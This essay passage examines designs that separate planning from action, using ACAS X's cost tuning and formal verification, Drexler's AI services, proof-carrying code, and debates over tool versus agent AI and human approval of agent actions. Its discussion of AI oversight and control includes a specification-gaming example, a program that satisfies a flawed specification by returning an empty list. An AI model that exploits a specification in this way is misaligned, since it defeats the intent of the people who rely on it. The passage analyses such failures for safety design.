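Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. In one situation, the chance of a near-collision at the next step is 5% without an alert and 1% with one. The expected penalty is 0.05 for silence and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for an alert, so the table's entry for that situation is an alert. In another situation, the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%. The expected penalty is 0.005 for silence and 0.011 for an alert, so the entry is silence. The lower expected penalty in each situation then goes into the calculation for the step before.

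This method accounts for every possible pair of flight paths without listing them, even though there are more pairs than particles in the universe. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

Some of the resulting advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be best to wait a moment and see which ends up higher, because early advice may turn out to be wrong. The advice also depends strictly on the model's assumptions. In a simplified model where pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the table gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, since it would come too late. A real pilot might react in three seconds, so the full model includes a wide range of reaction times.

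### The costs that people had to choose

ACAS X defines a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If this were the only penalty, the system would raise an alarm at the slightest risk, and pilots would soon stop trusting it. The engineers therefore also penalised starting an alert, strengthening it and reversing its direction, and added a small reward for ending it.

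Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjusting these penalties over 15 months. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of the climb and descend alerts that disrupt a flight most. The engineers raised the penalty for alerts in general and added one that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. In simulations, the ninth version gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS, with 59% less risk of a near-collision.

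An error in the model was harder to fix by adjusting penalties. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. The engineers had left these approaches out of the model because they are dangerous only if somebody makes a mistake. Without information about the runways, two aircraft descending side by side look like a threat. The project later developed a separate table for this situation.

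The layered design therefore left engineers with the problem Wentworth described. They had to turn "keep the aircraft apart without bothering the pilots" into numbers, and their first numbers were wrong. They found the errors by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters and simulating millions of others, which put nobody at risk.

### Checking 649 billion situations

Simulations sample only some of the possible encounters. To cover the rest, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) combines a mathematical proof with an exhaustive check of the table.

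They first worked out a "safe region" for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which the aircraft cannot come too close if the pilot follows the advice. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that these regions are safe. The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within a few seconds, with at least a certain acceleration.

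They then compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points of its grid. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table gave unsafe advice at about 2.3% of the points, or 15 billion, even though a safe alternative existed. The other 97.7% include situations in which no advice could have prevented a near-collision.

In one of the unsafe cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and another is 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate. They will pass each other in about 22 seconds. If both continue, each will move about 1,100 feet vertically in that time, leaving roughly 1,000 feet between them. But the table advises the lower aircraft not to climb. If it complies, it levels off after rising about 155 feet, while the other descends to within 90 feet of the first one's original height. The advice therefore reduces their vertical separation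 to only about 66 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. In other cases the table gave no advice when it should have. In one case, an aircraft was almost directly below another that was descending towards it, and the next advisory, a second later, could have come too late.

The 15 billion unsafe points would not necessarily all lead to collisions, because the analysis assumed that pilots would follow the first advisory for ever, but the real system can correct its advice a second later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the method to allow for later advisories. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, proved that under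 certain conditions a manoeuvre that avoids the collision always exists.

The original check also covered only the points of the grid, not the spaces between them, where the system blends the scores of neighbouring points. An advisory can have the best blended score without being the best at any of those points. Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking each advisory against the safe regions during the flight and replacing it if necessary, much as Scientist AI's guardrail would check an answer before releasing it.

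This case partly supports both men in the 2020 exchange. The table follows its rules perfectly and would still have sent aircraft towards each other, as Wentworth would expect. But the separation let engineers find the dangerous advice before the table was used in flight, because the harm can be stated in one sentence, a few numbers describe the situation, and an aircraft's motion over 30 seconds is fairly predictable.

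Replacing the table with a neural network makes the check harder. For a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce a table of more than two gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved some safety properties of these networks, but the proofs could take hours even though each network had only 300 hidden units. Large language models are far larger, with many billions of parameters.

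### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler applied a similar separation to AI as a whole in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could have all the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single agent with wide-ranging goals. In his model, "Comprehensive AI Services", general intelligence consists of many services, each with limited time and resources and a limited task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Other services would develop new ones.

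To plan a railway, for example, several systems could propose routes, others could look for flaws in them, and people could choose the route. None of the systems would need the goal of getting the railway built. Drexler also separated learning from acting, as ACAS X does. Improvement happens in research and development, and the finished service only performs its task.

This limits what any one service can do, but someone still has to decide where each task ends and which services may use each other's results. With a thousand services, there are almost 500,000 pairs to consider. In Wentworth's garage generator story, a design service and a publishing service could each do its job properly and together give everyone the plans for a bomb. Drexler's proposal therefore protects better against a system that pursues its own goals than against harm that nobody thought to look for.

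Some current advice for AI agents follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that a model only propose actions and a separate system authorise them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need confirmation from a person who has seen the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. For example, an office assistant might file a document by itself but need approval to send it to a customer. The paper warns that such approval may be only a formality, and it does not test the framework it proposes.

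### Answers that come with a proof

A stricter version would run an AI's output only if it came with a proof of safety. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to ordinary programs. In his "proof-carrying code", the supplier of a program includes a proof that the program obeys the user's safety rules, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one can be extremely hard, so the user does not have to trust the supplier.

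*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this to AI systems that affect the physical world. It requires a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause, and a verifier that uses the model to check that the actions meet the specification. The guarantee may be only a limit on the probability of harm.

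The same three requirements apply to the other designs, although they meet them in different ways:

| Design | Specification | World model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Costs of near-collisions and alerts; safe regions | How aircraft move and pilots react | Simulations, a theorem prover and a check of the table |
| AI services | Limits on each task and on access | How services affect each other and their users | Tests, rival AI systems and people |
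| Outputs with proofs | A formal statement of acceptable effects | A mathematical account of everything relevant that the output affects | A proof checker |

AI has recently become much better at producing proofs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model generated in one batch. Many of them were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The paper also cites a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers.

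This progress removes one obstacle, the shortage of people who could write formal proofs, which used to make the approach very expensive. It helps less with the other two requirements. Unlike a theorem in pure mathematics, a proof that a new drug is safe would need a world model that reliably describes the human body.

The specification can also be wrong when the proof is right. Suppose a company asks for a program to sort a list of customers, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The company also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but a specification for "do not harm public health" would leave far more room for such omissions.

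Experience with verified software suggests that the remaining errors tend to be outside the parts that were proved correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, from the specifications and from the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

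### Tools against agents

Even a workable separation may not last if systems without it are more useful. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a criticism of the organisation now called MIRI. He pointed out that Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, without trying to make anyone follow it. He expected that a much more intelligent system could work the same way, and thought MIRI had neglected this possibility when describing the danger of AI.

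In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents would outcompete tools. Branwen argued that agents are cheaper and faster because they do not wait for a person, and that they can become more intelligent because a system that chooses its own experiments, training data and calculations learns more from the same resources.

The first reason is strong when people approve every step. A program that takes ten seconds for each of 50 steps finishes in about eight minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking each step, the task takes 108 minutes. If the person checks only the plan and the final result, it takes 12 minutes, so a layered design can keep most of the speed. But a harmful step in the middle may then go unseen until it is over. The second reason is mostly about how a system learns. ACAS X shows that developers can use a lot of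 optimisation to produce a system and still fix its behaviour before anyone relies on it.

The market has moved much of the way towards Gwern's prediction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had replaced approval with monitoring. Across agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible. This is reassuring about a typical action, but at that rate a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones.

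Some work is now too large for anyone to check in detail. Genewein and colleagues mention the use of AI to translate Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in less than two weeks. A programmer reviewing 250 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to read it all. A team in a hurry has to depend largely on automatic tests.

The pressure is greatest in war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes weapons in which the computer suggests a target and a human operator approves it. In combat the operator may have only seconds to verify the suggestion, and studies have found automation bias in similar situations. The separation built into the design then does little in practice.

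Grey and Segerie also discuss reports about Lavender, an Israeli system said to score people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which someone could become a target. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants. If the reports are accurate, people controlled the instruction passed to the fast system, as the commenter proposed. But that instruction was a single number, and officers could not tell from it alone how many of the people who scored above it were civilians.

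### Where separation has lasted

Planning and fast action have stayed separate in several fields where regulators require it. Aviation authorities would not certify a collision avoidance system that rewrites its own table in flight, so an airline cannot gain an advantage by installing one. In the United States, the maker of a medical AI device generally needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the regulator has already authorised a plan for such changes. The European Union's AI Act will generally forbid users of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

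The medical rule separates learning from use, while the European rule separates a machine's answer from the action by putting people between them. Aviation suggests that the first kind of separation may last longer. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now follow a collision warning, which saves the seconds a pilot would need to react. The pilot no longer has to carry out the advice, but engineers still fix and test the logic behind it before the flight.

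Competition weakens a safeguard less when every competitor must keep it. An airline that alone had to wait years for approval of its software would fall behind, but when the rule covers every airline, none loses business to a rival that skipped the tests. Armies have no common regulator, and a commander who waits for a person to check each target may face an enemy who skips that check.
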